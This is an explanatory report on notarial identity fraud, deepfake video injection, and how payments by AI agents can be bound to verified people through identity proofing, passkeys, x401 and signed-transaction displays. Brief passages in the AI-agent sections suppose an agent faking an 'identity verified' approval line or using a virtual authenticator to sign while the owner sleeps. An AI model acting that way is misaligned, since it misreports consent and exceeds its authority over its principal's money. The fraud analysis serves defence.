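Nobody accused Fang's notary of joining the fraud. The negligence claim was about whether the notary was careless or was an honest professional deceived by a skilled impostor, and in practice the two often overlap. A federal case in Southern California may be a clearer example of successful impersonation. According to the National Notary Association, prosecutors allege that a group used the stolen identities of a homeowner and a supposed buyer to complete a fraudulent sale, and obtained about $975,000 in loan proceeds. The association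 cites the case to show how impersonators can deceive lenders, title companies and notaries. The investigation was still open when the association wrote about it.

In another remote session from the same association's files, the notary's carelessness is easier to establish. She did not examine the signer's identification properly and let a second person in the room help with the knowledge-based questions. Her own recording showed both lapses, and the signing turned out to be fraudulent. Her insurance covered the $75,000 in settlement and legal fees. A complicit notary would be harder to catch, at least on paper, because they can write a flawless certificate and a matching journal entry.

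The impostors who failed were mostly caught by people who looked for the real owner. In Charlotte, North Carolina, an impostor with a homeowner's personal information, including his driver's license, tried to borrow about $450,000 against the man's paid-off house. An attorney and a paralegal who was also a notary went to the house to check the borrower's identity in person, and discovered the impersonation. Inman (2026), a real estate news outlet, describes a fake seller whose contact details matched the listing and whose paperwork had no visible flaws. The title company compared those details with addresses, phone numbers and emails it had found independently in public sources. They didn't match, the company reached the actual owner, and the sale collapsed. Checking the licenses more closely might not have caught either fraud, since the first impostor had the victim's own license details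 and the second's paperwork looked fine.

### Genuine signers who were deceived

The record has the least evidence about genuine signers who were misled, pressured or unable to understand what they were signing, probably more because this fraud is hard to discover than because it is rare. If Ana signs away her house because her nephew told her the page was an insurance form, the name, the license and the seal are all genuine, so nothing in the notary's file would alert an investigator. Ana herself may not find out for years.

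Schemes aimed at people facing foreclosure are the most likely source of such cases. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California's *4 from San Fernando Valley Arrested Pursuant to Federal Indictment* announces charges over an alleged $17 million scheme that defrauded distressed homeowners, many of them elderly, and in some cases took their homes. One defendant was already under indictment over a supposed service for avoiding foreclosure. Frauds of that kind typically target the real owner, who wants help and will sign whatever the helper provides. To the extent that these owners signed for themselves, even a perfect identity check by a notary would not have protected them.

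A notary can sometimes notice that a signer is being deceived. The National Notary Association tells its members to watch for signers who seem confused about the property, and for a third party who controls the appointment and answers questions before the signer can. But a confident victim shows none of these signs. Deceived signers also have less legal protection than victims of forgery. In general, American courts can set aside a deed that someone obtained by lying about the deal, but they may let a later buyer keep the property if that buyer paid for it in good faith.

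### Deepfakes

A deepfake is synthetic video or audio that imitates a person. In a remote notarization, an impostor could feed a deepfake video into the session through software that the computer treats as a camera. The National Notary Association's 2024 paper *Digitally Disguised* calls this a video injection attack and reports that tools for it were for sale on the dark web. At the time, the association knew of no attempt in an actual notarization.

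According to the paper, personal knowledge is a weak point because a notary who already knows Ana can usually skip the license scan and the quiz. An impostor would then need only a convincing copy of her face and voice, or of those of a credible witness the notary knows. When the notary has never met the signer, a deepfake gets an impostor past the video call but not past the license scan or the quiz.

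An impostor may not even need a deepfake. A notary who has never seen the owner of a vacant lot can only compare the face on the screen with the face on the license, so the impostor can show her own face if she has a good enough fake license with her photograph on it. A deepfake helps more if she has stolen a real license. It also helps her conceal her identity, because the recording shows somebody else's face.

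In 2026 Proof, a company formerly called Notarize that sells remote notarization and deepfake detection, announced that it had stopped a deepfake in a real session. JBizNews' *‘An endless battle’*, a repost of a HousingWire article, reports that someone used AI to impersonate the owner of a vacant lot in Maryland during a live video session, in a sale worth roughly $100,000. The article doesn't name any police force, court, title company or owner, and none appears to have confirmed the attempt, so the only source so far is Proof, which benefits from the claim.

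Deepfake fraud in notarization is still plausible. In a live demonstration, Proof's product manager put a false face over his own using off-the-shelf software that he said took 15 minutes to set up. Other evidence comes from people with nothing to sell. In 2024 a woman handling a Florida property sale realized that the supposed owner was an AI fake, according to The Real Deal's *Industry fears become a reality as scammers embrace AI* (2024), and the Broward County Property Appraiser's office confirmed that it was working on an AI real estate fraud case. That case did not involve a notary, but it shows that people had begun trying to impersonate property sellers with AI.

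Defenses exist, but it is unclear how reliably they work in real sessions. Platforms can test for liveness, for example by asking the signer to turn her head, but the request warns an impostor. The association prefers that notaries watch, without telling the signer, for unnatural blinking, odd skin and lips that don't match the words. Proof's manager says current fakes also warp when a hand passes in front of the face. Such flaws tend to disappear as the software improves. Checks on the device, the location and the age of an email address may stay effective longer, because they don't depend on how convincing the face looks.

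### What the FBI's $275 million measures

Articles about notarial fraud often cite the FBI's figure for real estate losses, which is based on complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts those losses at $275,110,419 in 2025, up 58% from $173,586,820 in 2024. Real estate complaints rose 32%, from 9,359 to 12,368.

The category covers money that people lose on real estate investments or to rental and timeshare scams. Its definition does not mention deeds, mortgages or notaries. For example, it includes a deposit that a tenant pays on an apartment that doesn't exist, a transaction that involves no notary.

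The total also leaves out some cases because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. A stolen deed, for example, might appear under identity theft. In August 2025, individuals wired more than $449,000 after an email from someone posing as their attorneys. The bureau describes this as both a real estate incident and business email compromise, a category with more than $3 billion in losses. The figures also include only fraud that victims noticed and reported. We therefore can't use this total to work out how much notarial fraud cost or whether it rose.

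The 58% increase is partly due to the choice of starting year. Losses in the category reached $397 million in 2022, according to an April article by Inman (2026), so 2025 was well below the peak. AI accounts for a small share of reported losses so far. National Mortgage News counts 115 AI-related complaints in the category, with $2.7 million in losses. That count would not include victims who never realized that a face or a document was synthetic.

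### Is paper or video safer?

No title insurer, state regulator, prosecutor or researcher appears to have published a comparison of fraud rates for paper and remote notarization. The closest data come from the actuarial firm Milliman, which studied more than 161,000 title insurance claims over a decade for the American Land Title Association. According to the National Notary Association's summary of the study, fraud and forgery made up about 40% of claim costs on refinanced loans and 20% on purchases. The average refinance fraud claim cost about $207,000, against about $30,000 for other claims. The summary does not separate paper from video notarization. Maryland cannot yet say how common deed fraud is by any method, but a task force is expected to start assessing that before the end of 2026, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Understand the Risk of Deed or Title Fraud*.

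A fair comparison would need, for each method,

fraud rate = fraudulent notarizations ÷ all notarizations of the same kind

The fraud rate for each method of notarization should include frauds discovered years later and leave out attempts that somebody stopped. A remote platform can log every failed attempt automatically, whereas a notary who sends a suspicious visitor away may write nothing down, so counting attempts would make video look worse. The total number of notarizations is harder to establish, because platforms can count their sessions but nobody counts paper notarizations, and some states don't require a journal. Recorded deeds could provide a total for both methods. Where certificates disclose the use of video, a county could sort its deeds by method and match them against insurance claims and court judgments. Researchers would then have to compare similar properties, since impostors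 often pose as sellers of distant vacant lots, and real sellers of such lots are also more likely to sign by video.

Even that would measure only the frauds that someone discovered:

recorded rate = true rate × share of frauds discovered

Suppose, using invented numbers, that impostors sign 20 of every 100,000 paper deeds and 12 of every 100,000 video deeds. If investigators eventually establish 40% of the paper frauds and 75% of the video frauds, the statistics will include 8 paper frauds and 9 video frauds. Video would look slightly worse although it was much safer. The gap in discovery is realistic, because an owner like Fang can show a court a recording of the stranger who impersonated her, while the owner in a paper case may have only her denial against a notary's certificate. A recording should also deter some impostors from trying, which would lower the true fraud rate even if the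 rate in the statistics stayed level or rose.

Supporters of video notarization have long argued that it is safer. *The deed is done* (2013), an article on Virginia's early law, pointed out that a notary with a paper document usually cannot tell whether a driver's license is forged, and concluded that online signing resists fraud better because it adds identity checks. The tamper-evident file also lets the recipient detect a seal taken from another deed, provided they check the file and not a printout. Proof's chief executive, Pat Kinsel, told HousingWire that fraud is "returning to paper channels". That would be good evidence for video if true, but Kinsel offered no figures.

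However, the FBI's warning about vacant land scams (2026) mentions information that impersonators buy on the dark web or from hackers, which could well include answers to the quiz. It also lists refusing to meet in person as a sign of the scam, and a video session gives the impostor an acceptable way to avoid meeting. The impostor can try from anywhere, and can try another notary the next day. AI-made licenses now reproduce some of the security features that examiners look for, which weakens ID checks both in person and by video.

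The strongest argument for video notarization is the recording, which seems to have supplied the evidence of what went wrong in both the Fang case and the $75,000 case. There is much less support for the claim that remote services are better at keeping impostors out, and that claim gets weaker as synthetic video improves. For Ana's bank, which has to settle a dispute afterwards, a recorded session is probably more useful than an unrecorded one in an office. A buyer who needs to stop a fraud before paying would do better to look for the owner independently, whichever notarization method the seller uses.

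### The same failures with AI agents

An agent could attach a line to its payment request that reads "Approved by Ana, identity verified". A bank that accepts the line because it is in the right place is doing what the Wyoming clerks did with each stamp. Faking the line would cost much less than $150, and the agent might even produce it by mistake. Digital signatures are better than stamps because a signature copied from another request fails when the bank checks it. But the bank has to check it, and has to know whose key it is checking against. The bank may also lose the warning that helped in Wyoming, where the fraudulent filings looked alike, because an agent's honest requests look alike too.

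Bad enrolment could do more damage with agents than with notaries. An impostor who fools a notary gets one deed and has to pass another check to get the next, but one who persuades an issuer to put Ana's name on a key can use that key for every payment until someone cancels it. Kinsel argues for lasting digital identities because each new identity check is an opportunity for fraud. Fewer checks do mean fewer chances to cheat, but each success gives the impostor more, so the first check would have to be much better than a quiz and a blurry license.

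The habit that stopped the impostors in North Carolina and in Inman's account would also work well for requests from AI agents. If Ana's agent asks for an unusually large transfer, the bank can contact her at the phone number she gave when she opened the account, not one that arrived with the request. This works against a forged approval or a thief who enrolled a key in her name after she opened the account, as long as the thief hasn't also taken over her phone. It fails if an impostor opened the account, because the number on file is then the impostor's.

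It does little for an owner who has been deceived. A fraudster who has convinced Ana that the roofer needs the whole price today doesn't have to forge anything or steal her key, because she will instruct her agent, unlock her phone and approve the payment herself. If the bank calls to check, she will confirm that she wants to pay. A misleading approval screen could have the same effect without a fraudster.

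## Tying a verified person to a signing key

When Ana's bank receives a valid signature, it has to trace how the key was linked to her name. An issuer checked someone's identity, created a credential in Ana's name and linked it to a key on a phone. Someone then unlocked the key and signed. If Ana ever lost the phone, the issuer also let someone back into the account and linked a new key. An impostor needs to defeat only one of these steps to sign as Ana.

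### Checking who Ana is

The main American standard for the first step is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). It divides identity proofing into three tasks. The issuer first collects enough information to distinguish Ana from everyone else it serves. It then checks that her documents are genuine and her details are correct, and finally confirms that the person presenting the documents is Ana. The third task is necessary because a thief with Ana's real driver's license would pass the first two.

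The guidelines set three identity assurance levels. Level 1 needs one piece of evidence. Ana could use her phone account as that evidence by entering a code the issuer sends to her phone. A thief with her phone could do the same if he also knew her Social Security number and the other details the issuer checks.

Level 2 needs more evidence. Ana could combine a driver's license with a bank or phone account, use two documents as strong as the license, or use a single document that carries its issuer's digital signature, such as a passport with a chip. In a remote check she must then show that everything she presented is hers, by one of three routes:

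- Software compares her live face with the photograph on the license or in official records.
- She logs in to an account connected with the evidence, or unlocks a digital identity document on her phone.
- A trained employee compares her face with the photograph, or she returns a code that the issuer mailed to the address on her license.

The mailed code is the easiest route for Ana's son to impersonate her, because he can borrow her license, read a code from her phone and pick up the letter. NIST acknowledges that family members can intercept such letters. The issuer must also notify Ana that someone completed the check, but that notice may go to the same mailbox. Issuers that offer several routes have to record which one the applicant used and make that record available to relying parties. Ana's bank should ask for it, because the bank can't tell from "level 2" alone whether anyone compared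 a face.

A stranger might instead forge a license. Under the guidelines, software that inspects photographed documents may accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. If 10,000 people applied and 100 of them used forged licenses, software at both limits would accept 10 forgeries and turn away 990 honest applicants. The issuer must also check the details against reliable records, which should catch an invented identity. That check may not catch a thief who prints her own photograph beside Ana's details, because level 2 lets the issuer compare the applicant's face with the photograph on the card.

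Under NIST's rules, issuers can't use the knowledge quiz found in many remote notarizations to verify identity at any assurance level. They may ask such questions only as an extra fraud check. NIST also considers all remote identity proofing vulnerable to injected deepfake video, so issuers must look for virtual cameras and, in live sessions, ask for unpredictable movements, such as passing an object in front of the face.

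Level 2 doesn't require anyone to meet Ana, even by video. If an employee attends, the issuer must have trained them to recognize coercion, but if the check is automated, nobody is there to notice the roofer behind the laptop. The issuer doesn't have to record the session either. A level 2 credential may therefore rest on a better identity check than a remote notarization but leave the bank with less evidence to review afterwards.

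Level 3 requires Ana to come to a site the issuer controls, where a trained employee deals with her directly or through a supervised kiosk. The issuer keeps a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint, partly so that she can't easily deny later that she enrolled. It also hands over or enrolls her first key in an attended session. This would stop the son from using the borrowed license and stolen letter to enroll as Ana, but few people would make the trip to let an agent buy groceries.

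### Linking the identity to a key

After the check, the issuer opens an account for Ana and links a key to it. Linking the key in the same session is safest, because the person who passed the check is still there. If she adds the key later, a level 2 issuer has to confirm that the same person has come back, by asking for a code or comparing a biometric with one it collected earlier. A thief who couldn't pass the check himself might wait for Ana to pass it, then steal the code and link his own key to her verified account.

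The signing key may be a passkey. To make one, Ana's phone creates a key pair, sends the public key to one website and keeps the private key. CADE Project's *W3C proposes Web Authentication Level 3 as a web standard* explains that each passkey works only with a specific website or service, so Ana can't use her bank passkey with a merchant. For merchants she has never dealt with, an issuer can sign a credential that identifies a separate key in a wallet app.

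W3C's *Web Authentication*, the technical standard behind passkeys, defines an exchange in which the website sends a challenge and the device replies with a signed message. If Ana logs in to her bank, the exchange works like this:

1. The bank sends a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
2. Ana's browser records the challenge and the address of the site in a short file called the client data.
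3. Her phone asks for her face, fingerprint or PIN. It then prepares the authenticator data, which contains a hash of the site's name, several yes-or-no flags and a counter.
4. The phone signs both pieces:

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ *H*(client data))

The symbol ‖ means the phone joins the two strings. The real bank would reject an old signature that a thief reused, because the challenge would be wrong, and a signature that a fake bank site collected, because the address would be wrong.

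However, this signature approves a login. Nothing in it mentions the roofer or $4,800. A bank that wants the signature to cover a payment can compute the challenge from the payment details:

challenge = *H*(payment details ‖ random number)

Ana's key would then have signed those details, although she would have seen only what the screen showed her.

### The "user present" and "user verified" flags

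Two of the flags describe what happened at the device. "User present" means that someone, who could be anyone, interacted with it, for example by touching a security key. "User verified" means that the device also matched a fingerprint, face or PIN with one stored on it. Because the matching happens on the device, the bank learns that it succeeded but doesn't receive the fingerprint or the person's name.

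Neither flag identifies a legal person. If Ana's son has added his fingerprint to her tablet, or knows the PIN, "user verified" will be on when he signs. The bank learns that the device accepted the signer, and it gets Ana's name from its own record of who registered the key.

The device also sets these flags itself. Web developers test their sites with virtual authenticators, programs that can turn on both flags without a person present. If an agent controlled such a program and had registered the program's key on Ana's account, it could send the bank a valid signature with "user present" and "user verified" both on while Ana was asleep.

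Hardware attestation is a partial defense. Some devices that create a key also supply a statement, signed with a manufacturer's key, that the new key is stored in a particular model of device. The bank can then accept only models that check the user properly and never release a private key. Manufacturers usually share one attestation key among many thousands of devices to protect their customers' privacy, so the statement identifies the model but not Ana's own device. Many consumer passkeys come without attestation, so a bank that required it would reject many ordinary phones.

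### Copies and lost phones

If a passkey exists only on Ana's phone, she loses it when she loses the phone. Apple, Google and other companies therefore copy passkeys to a person's other devices through a cloud account, but a thief may be able to take over that account and download the key. Some password managers also let people share passkeys with their families. If Ana shares hers with her son, either of them could make the same signature.

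W3C's latest version of the standard, which it proposed for final approval in July 2026, includes two flags that help with this. PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* lists them as BE ("backup eligible") and BS ("backup state"). They show whether a key can have copies and whether it currently has one, but not how many copies exist or who holds them. The FIDO Alliance told NIST that people can sometimes use a synced key on another device without user verification, so a bank should check the "user verified" flag on every signature.

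NIST accepted synced keys in a 2024 supplement, which it withdrew in August 2025 because the revised guidelines included its contents (NIST, 2024). Corbado, a company that publishes guidance on passkeys for banks, says synced keys meet authentication assurance level 2. That scale measures how securely a person logs in and is separate from the identity levels. A user could open an account under an invented name, never show a document, and still log in with a passkey at authentication level 2.

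Suppose Ana loses her phone and has no copy of her signing key. She might recover her account with a code she printed earlier, a code the issuer sends her, help from a contact she named in advance, or a new identity check. A thief could pretend to be Ana and ask for a replacement key. If the issuer required a face comparison when Ana enrolled but requires only a texted code to replace her key, the thief only has to take over her phone number. The issuer would then treat the new key as belonging to the person it originally checked, and nothing in the key's signatures would show that a different person holds it.

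The 2025 guidelines introduced new recovery methods, according to PasswordsCon's *What's new in SP 800-63-4* (2025). NIST and the FIDO Alliance both favor linking several keys to an account at the start, so that people rarely need recovery. This seems right, though the son could also use a spare security key kept in a kitchen drawer. In a dispute, the bank should find out when the issuer linked the signing key and whether a recovery came shortly before the payment. A key linked on Wednesday and used to pay an unknown roofer on Thursday is much weaker evidence against Ana than one she has used for three years.

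### Four ways to name or count a person

An issuer that checks documents is only one way to connect a key with a human being. The table compares it with three alternatives.

| Method | Who checks the person | What Ana's bank learns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform account, such as an email login | Often nobody | The same account has come back | Anyone can open one in Ana's name |
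| Identity-proofed credential | An issuer, to a stated level | Her name, or selected facts about her | An impostor passes the check or the recovery process |
| EU qualified signature | A provider under government supervision | The name on the certificate and the exact text signed | Someone else uses her signing key and PIN |
| Proof of personhood | A system that looks for duplicates | A unique human exists | The verified person sells or lends the account |

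A platform account is more useful than the table shows when Ana has used it for years, because its history links the agent's instruction to the person who has been reading her mail and paying her bills. But that link is inferred from habit, and the company that runs the platform may be unable or unwilling to testify about it.

The qualified signature is the only one of the four with a legal effect fixed by statute. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014, it has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature, and every member state must recognize it. To qualify, the signature must come from a certified signing device and be based on a certificate from a supervised provider that has verified the signer's identity. The signer must also be able to keep the signing key under her sole control. If a qualified provider causes a loss by failing to meet its obligations, the law presumes that the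 provider was at fault unless it proves otherwise, which gives it a good reason to check identities carefully.

Courts cannot reject other electronic signatures merely because they are electronic or not qualified, but the person relying on one may have to prove more than with a qualified signature. In Germany, for example, if a qualified signature verifies, the court presumes that the declaration is genuine unless facts raise serious doubt about whether the key's owner made it. If a German court heard Ana's case and she said only "I never agreed", she would probably lose. She could still argue that the roofer deceived or threatened her, as she could with a handwritten signature. And if she had given her agent the PIN, its signatures would pass every technical check, even on text she had never seen.

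The EU digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds official identity data and other credentials. Under a 2024 amendment, each member state must offer at least one by the end of 2026. People can use it to disclose a single fact, such as being over 18, and to make qualified signatures, which are free at least for private purposes. Disclosure and signing are separate acts, so if Ana uses the wallet to tell a merchant her name, she has identified herself but not signed a contract.

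Proof of personhood goes in nearly the opposite direction. World ID, the best-known system, uses a camera device called the Orb to photograph a person's eyes and check that the same irises have not enrolled before. The person's phone keeps a secret, and can then prove to a website that it belongs to someone in the enrolled group without revealing which one. In the original design, the phone also computes a number of roughly this form:

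nullifier = *H*(secret, website and action)

The same person always produces the same nullifier for the same action on one website, so the site can refuse a second attempt. Another website gets a different nullifier and can't link the two. This works well for limiting free trials to one per human, however many agents that human runs. It doesn't help Ana's bank, because a proof made by the roofer would look just as valid. The proof also shows only that a unique human enrolled, and that person can later hand the phone to someone else.

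### x401, a protocol for asking who is behind an agent

Proof, a company that already checked people's identities remotely to notarize documents, now also sells credentials for use with AI agents. In June 2026, it launched x401, an open protocol that lets a website request evidence from an agent about the person behind it (Proof, 2026). The specification, Proof's *x401*, is still a draft. Its editors work at Proof and the stablecoin company Circle, and its reviewers include employees of Visa, OpenAI and Okta.

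Suppose Ana's agent tries to open a bank account for her. The website replies with a proof request, which lists the facts it needs, for example that an issuer has verified her to a certain level. The request can also name the issuers that the website trusts. The website should sign the request, which contains a one-time number. The agent is not allowed to change the request. It passes the request to Ana's wallet, or gives her a link to a page that can open it.

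Ana authorizes the wallet to answer, and the wallet returns a result containing the one-time number. The agent then repeats its original request to the website with the result attached. The website checks the result's cryptographic protection and one-time number, and confirms that the result was meant for it. It also checks that the credential contains the right facts, comes from an acceptable issuer and is still valid. The website may then issue a token so that Ana doesn't have to repeat the process at each step. The token in the specification's example lasts five minutes.

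A successful exchange is decent evidence that the holder of a verified credential took part. By default, it is not evidence about the agent, because the result is bound to the website and linking it to a particular agent is optional. If the website leaves its request unsigned, a malicious page can show the same request to Ana, collect her answer and pass it off as its own user's. The specification warns about this attack and recommends signed requests, which a wallet can refuse to answer if they come from an unapproved address.

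The specification also leaves payment to other protocols, so the basic exchange contains nothing about the $4,800 or the roofer. A website can ask separately for evidence of what Ana delegated, but how she could let an agent answer proof requests without her remains an open question. Proof advertises more than the protocol requires. It writes in its launch announcement that the service verifies "scope and action", and on its product page that the agent presents a "signed mandate". Both may describe x401 combined with other products. An earlier draft of Proof's *x401* identified the agent in the request to the wallet. In the current version, the website writes the request, which protects better against phishing but gives less information about which agent is asking.

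The company's claims about its market deserve similar caution. It reports securing more than $640 billion in transactions. The launch announcement gives its customer count as 10,000 organizations, while *The Five Levels of Verified Identity For the Agent Economy* (Louie, 2026), a company article published the next day, gives "more than 8,000". Both figures could be true under different definitions of a customer, but neither document provides a definition. Louie wrongly claims that signing each transaction with a verified identity would end authorized push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades the victim to send the money. A deceived victim would sign too, and the signature would make it harder for her to get the money back if her bank treated it as proof that she agreed.

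Some of the company's credentials are easier to confirm. Louie says that Kantara certified the company's identity checks at NIST level 2 and that Schellman audited the service that issues its certificates. Adoption is at an early stage. Jadhav (2026), in *Proof, Superfluid test reusable identity for AI-agent wallet*, reported that Proof and Superfluid Finance were testing reusable identity credentials in September for agents that propose transactions through a wallet. A month later, Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, reported that Amazon and JPMorgan were blocking agents. It is unclear whether better identity checks would change this, since a company may have other reasons to keep agents out.

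### Privacy, missing documents and reliance on one issuer

A merchant selling Ana a lamp doesn't need her name. Credentials with selective disclosure let her show only that an issuer has verified her, though sites that see the same credential repeatedly may be able to link her visits. The x401 specification recommends asking for as little information as possible. It also lets a website mention a charge before Ana reveals personal details, so that she doesn't reveal them for a service she can't afford.

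This privacy can make disputes harder to resolve. If the merchant knows only that a verified adult approved the purchase, somebody else must be able to connect the approval with Ana. The issuer could keep a sealed record and open it on a court's order, but then it can also learn where she shops. If nobody can connect the proof with her, it can't be used later to show that she was the buyer. Identifying her can also become harder over time, because NIST's rules require an issuer to delete personal information after an account closes, subject to its retention rules. The more private design is clearly better for buying a lamp, but the parties to a house sale or a large loan will want the name from the start.

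Requiring verified credentials would also exclude some people. NIST lists many who may struggle with the usual checks, including people without documents, older and disabled people, homeless people, victims of identity theft and people without a bank account. It recommends that issuers provide trusted referees, who are trained staff who can weigh other evidence. An issuer may also let someone vouch for the applicant, after checking the identity of the person vouching to at least the same level. But referees cost money and are not compulsory in most cases. Proof of personhood doesn't require documents, but applicants need to be near an enrollment device and willing to let it scan their eyes. If banks accept agents only from customers with level 2 credentials, some of the people who would benefit most from an agent's help with paperwork won't be able to use one.

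Depending on a single issuer is risky even for people with perfect documents. If Ana's only accepted credential comes from one company, a mistaken fraud alert there could stop her agent from dealing with anyone. A stolen issuer key would be worse because, as Louie points out, it would cast doubt on every credential the key had ever signed. x401 is open to any issuer, not just Proof, and Zetrix has documented its own wallet for it. But each website chooses which issuers to trust, and most will probably begin with one or two. The EU spreads the risk across many supervised providers and publishes lists of them, which an x401 request can cite. An American service could reduce its dependence by accepting at least two unrelated issuers and letting customers prove who they are in person.

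## Showing the person what they are approving

Suppose every step from Ana's driver's license to her signing key went well, and the bank is sure that she unlocked her phone herself. Her signature still covers a string of data that may differ from what her screen showed. If the screen showed "Pay roofer's deposit: $4,800" but the data specified a $48,000 payment to a stranger, her signature would be valid for the $48,000 payment, although she never agreed to it.

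Security engineers call the remedy "what you see is what you sign". With *m* again standing for the message that Ana's key signs, the rule needs three conditions:

- **A trusted display.** Neither the agent nor malware can alter the screen, and the screen's text comes from *m* itself, not from somebody's description of it. (One payment protocol for agents gives such a screen a formal role.)
- **Complete and readable terms.** If two payments differ in a way that matters to Ana, their displays must differ too, in words she understands.
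- **Exact coverage.** Her key signs *m* and nothing else, and the bank carries out *m* and nothing else.

A screen that reads only "Pay deposit: $4,800" is incomplete, but adding details makes it harder to read. A screen could list every detail of a contract, and Ana might still not understand what she was approving.

Cryptocurrency users already face this problem, since they sign payments with their own keys and usually can't reverse them. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 people about the requests their wallet apps ask them to sign. Most said they check the amount (78%) and the recipient's address (71%), but few look at details such as the expiration time. 64% relied mainly on a familiar interface or brand, which a thief can copy.

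### Designs that tie the screen to the signature

If Ana banked in the European Union, the law would already require part of this. The EU's *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* include a rule called dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code that authorizes the payment must be specific to both. A bank could meet the rule by computing

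code = *F*(Ana's secret, amount, payee, one-time number)

where *F* is a cryptographic function. If the agent then changed $4,800 to $4,900, or swapped the roofer's account for another, the code would no longer match. The bank must also protect the information on Ana's screen from alteration at every stage, which comes close to requiring a trusted display.

The rule links the code only to the amount and the payee. A warning that the deposit is non-refundable could be missing from the screen without affecting the code. For a batch of payments, the code has to match the total and the list of payees, but the rule doesn't require it to match how much each payee gets. Because the code needs an exact sum, dynamic linking suits approving a single act much better than granting a standing permission to spend up to $5,000.

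EU lawmakers are replacing the wider payment law. Berryman noted in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) that the Council of the EU adopted its positions on the new texts on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament still had to vote before the texts could become law.

Web browsers are getting a similar tool. A bank can already compute a passkey's challenge from the payment details, but W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft standard, calls this a misuse of the challenge, which is meant only to block reused signatures. Each bank would also have to invent its own format, and nothing would determine what the customer sees. Under the draft, a payment works like this:

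1. The merchant's site gives the browser the payee, the amount, the card and a one-time challenge from the bank.
2. The browser shows the payment details in its own dialog, outside the site's control.
3. Ana agrees and unlocks her passkey.
4. Her device signs the details along with the challenge, and the merchant forwards the result.
5. The bank checks the signature and compares the details with the payment it is about to make.

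A malicious website can't skip the dialog or change the signed details. W3C promises this only for websites and their scripts, so it wouldn't hold against malware in the browser or an agent with full control of the computer. Some regulators may not accept a passkey with copies elsewhere as proof that Ana had her phone, so the browser can also add a signature from a second key that never leaves the device.

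The FIDO Alliance lists the signed transaction details among the design's main benefits. Chrome supports the design, and in July 2025 Chromestatus's *Intent to Ship* announced a redesigned dialog for Android. But the draft can't advance until two independent implementations work together.

A separate device with its own screen protects against an infected computer, provided the device isn't infected too. In 2012, criminals stole more than €36 million from 30,000 customers of European banks that texted payment details and a code to the customer's phone. The customers had installed malware on their phones after malware on their computers prompted them to. Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016), in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, conclude from such cases that a device that accepts new software can't be trusted to confirm payments. By that standard, a phone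 that runs Ana's agent couldn't be trusted either.

Several single-purpose devices let users approve payments. One from IBM, which the Swiss bank UBS sold to customers for €50, has a small screen and buttons to confirm or abort. The user only has to compare the details on the screen with the payment she intended and press a button, but if she presses "confirm" without looking, an altered payment goes through.

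The Sm@rt TAN-plus, a €15 device that many German banks used, has a keypad and a slot for a bank card. The customer retypes some of the payment details, and the card computes a code from what she typed. If malware has changed the payment or she makes a typing error, the code doesn't match and the bank rejects the payment. *Towards a Virtual Bank for Evaluating Security Aspects* (2016) uses the name "What You Enter Is What You Sign" for an authorization method it set out to test. The name fits retyping because the customer's inattention stops the payment instead of approving it.

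### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM. Other accounts put the loss at $1.4 billion or $1.5 billion. Major news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed approval from at least three authorized people. They reviewed and signed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the request they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

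The signers used a web page run by another company, Safe. DL News reported that the security firm Sygnia had traced the attack to malicious code from Safe's systems and had found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. A second firm, Verichains, came to the same conclusion. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers had deceived one of Safe's developers earlier that month and used his access to change what the signers saw.

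Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) gives two reasons why the signers couldn't see what they were signing: the altered page and blind signing, which means approving data that the signer can't read as ordinary terms. Either problem alone might not have been enough for the hack to succeed. For example, a signer with a false page but a readable second screen could have noticed that the two didn't match.

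The case is useful because so much else worked. The keys belonged to the right people, who had the authority to sign and did so themselves, and their signatures were valid for the exact data that moved the money. An auditor with only those signatures would have concluded that Bybit chose to give up control of its wallet.

Having several signers didn't help either, because they all relied on the same page. Suppose each of three people misses a bad transaction 10% of the time (an invented figure). If they check it separately, all three miss it about once in 1,000 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but if they all look at the same false screen, they can all miss it every time. A company that requires three people to approve its agent's payments should have them read the terms on displays that don't depend on the same software.

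### Do people notice altered details?

Even when a trusted display works, the person still has to look at it. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested online banking in which the bank texts the customer the payment details and a code. The customer is supposed to compare the details with the payment she meant to make and copy the code only if they match. In some trials, the experimenters altered the destination account number.

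The table compares their results with those of later experiments. Alhanahnah and Chadwick tested a simulated device that displayed payment details and a version that also read them aloud. Qin and Duan compared an ordinary wallet screen with one that explained each request in plain language and colored it by risk.

| Experiment | Participants | What they should have caught | Share who caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
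| AlZomai and colleagues | 92 | Half of the account number's eight digits changed | 79% |
| AlZomai and colleagues | 92 | One digit changed | 39% |
| Alhanahnah and Chadwick, in person | 10 students | One digit changed | 30% with a display, 60% with added speech |
| Alhanahnah and Chadwick, online | 413 | One or more digits changed | 12% with a display, 33% with added speech |
| Qin and Duan | 128 stated | A request for unlimited spending | 63.5% on the ordinary screen, 90.2% with explanations |
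| Qin and Duan | 128 stated | A phishing request | 67.3% on the ordinary screen, 82.3% with explanations |

The participants weren't risking their own money, so these percentages aren't estimates of how often Ana would notice a change on her own phone. In Alhanahnah and Chadwick's online trial, many people probably accepted everything without looking, to get paid sooner. All ten students used the display first and the speaking version second, so practice may explain some of their improvement. Qin and Duan state that 128 people took part, but their percentages and statistical tests match a sample of 103.

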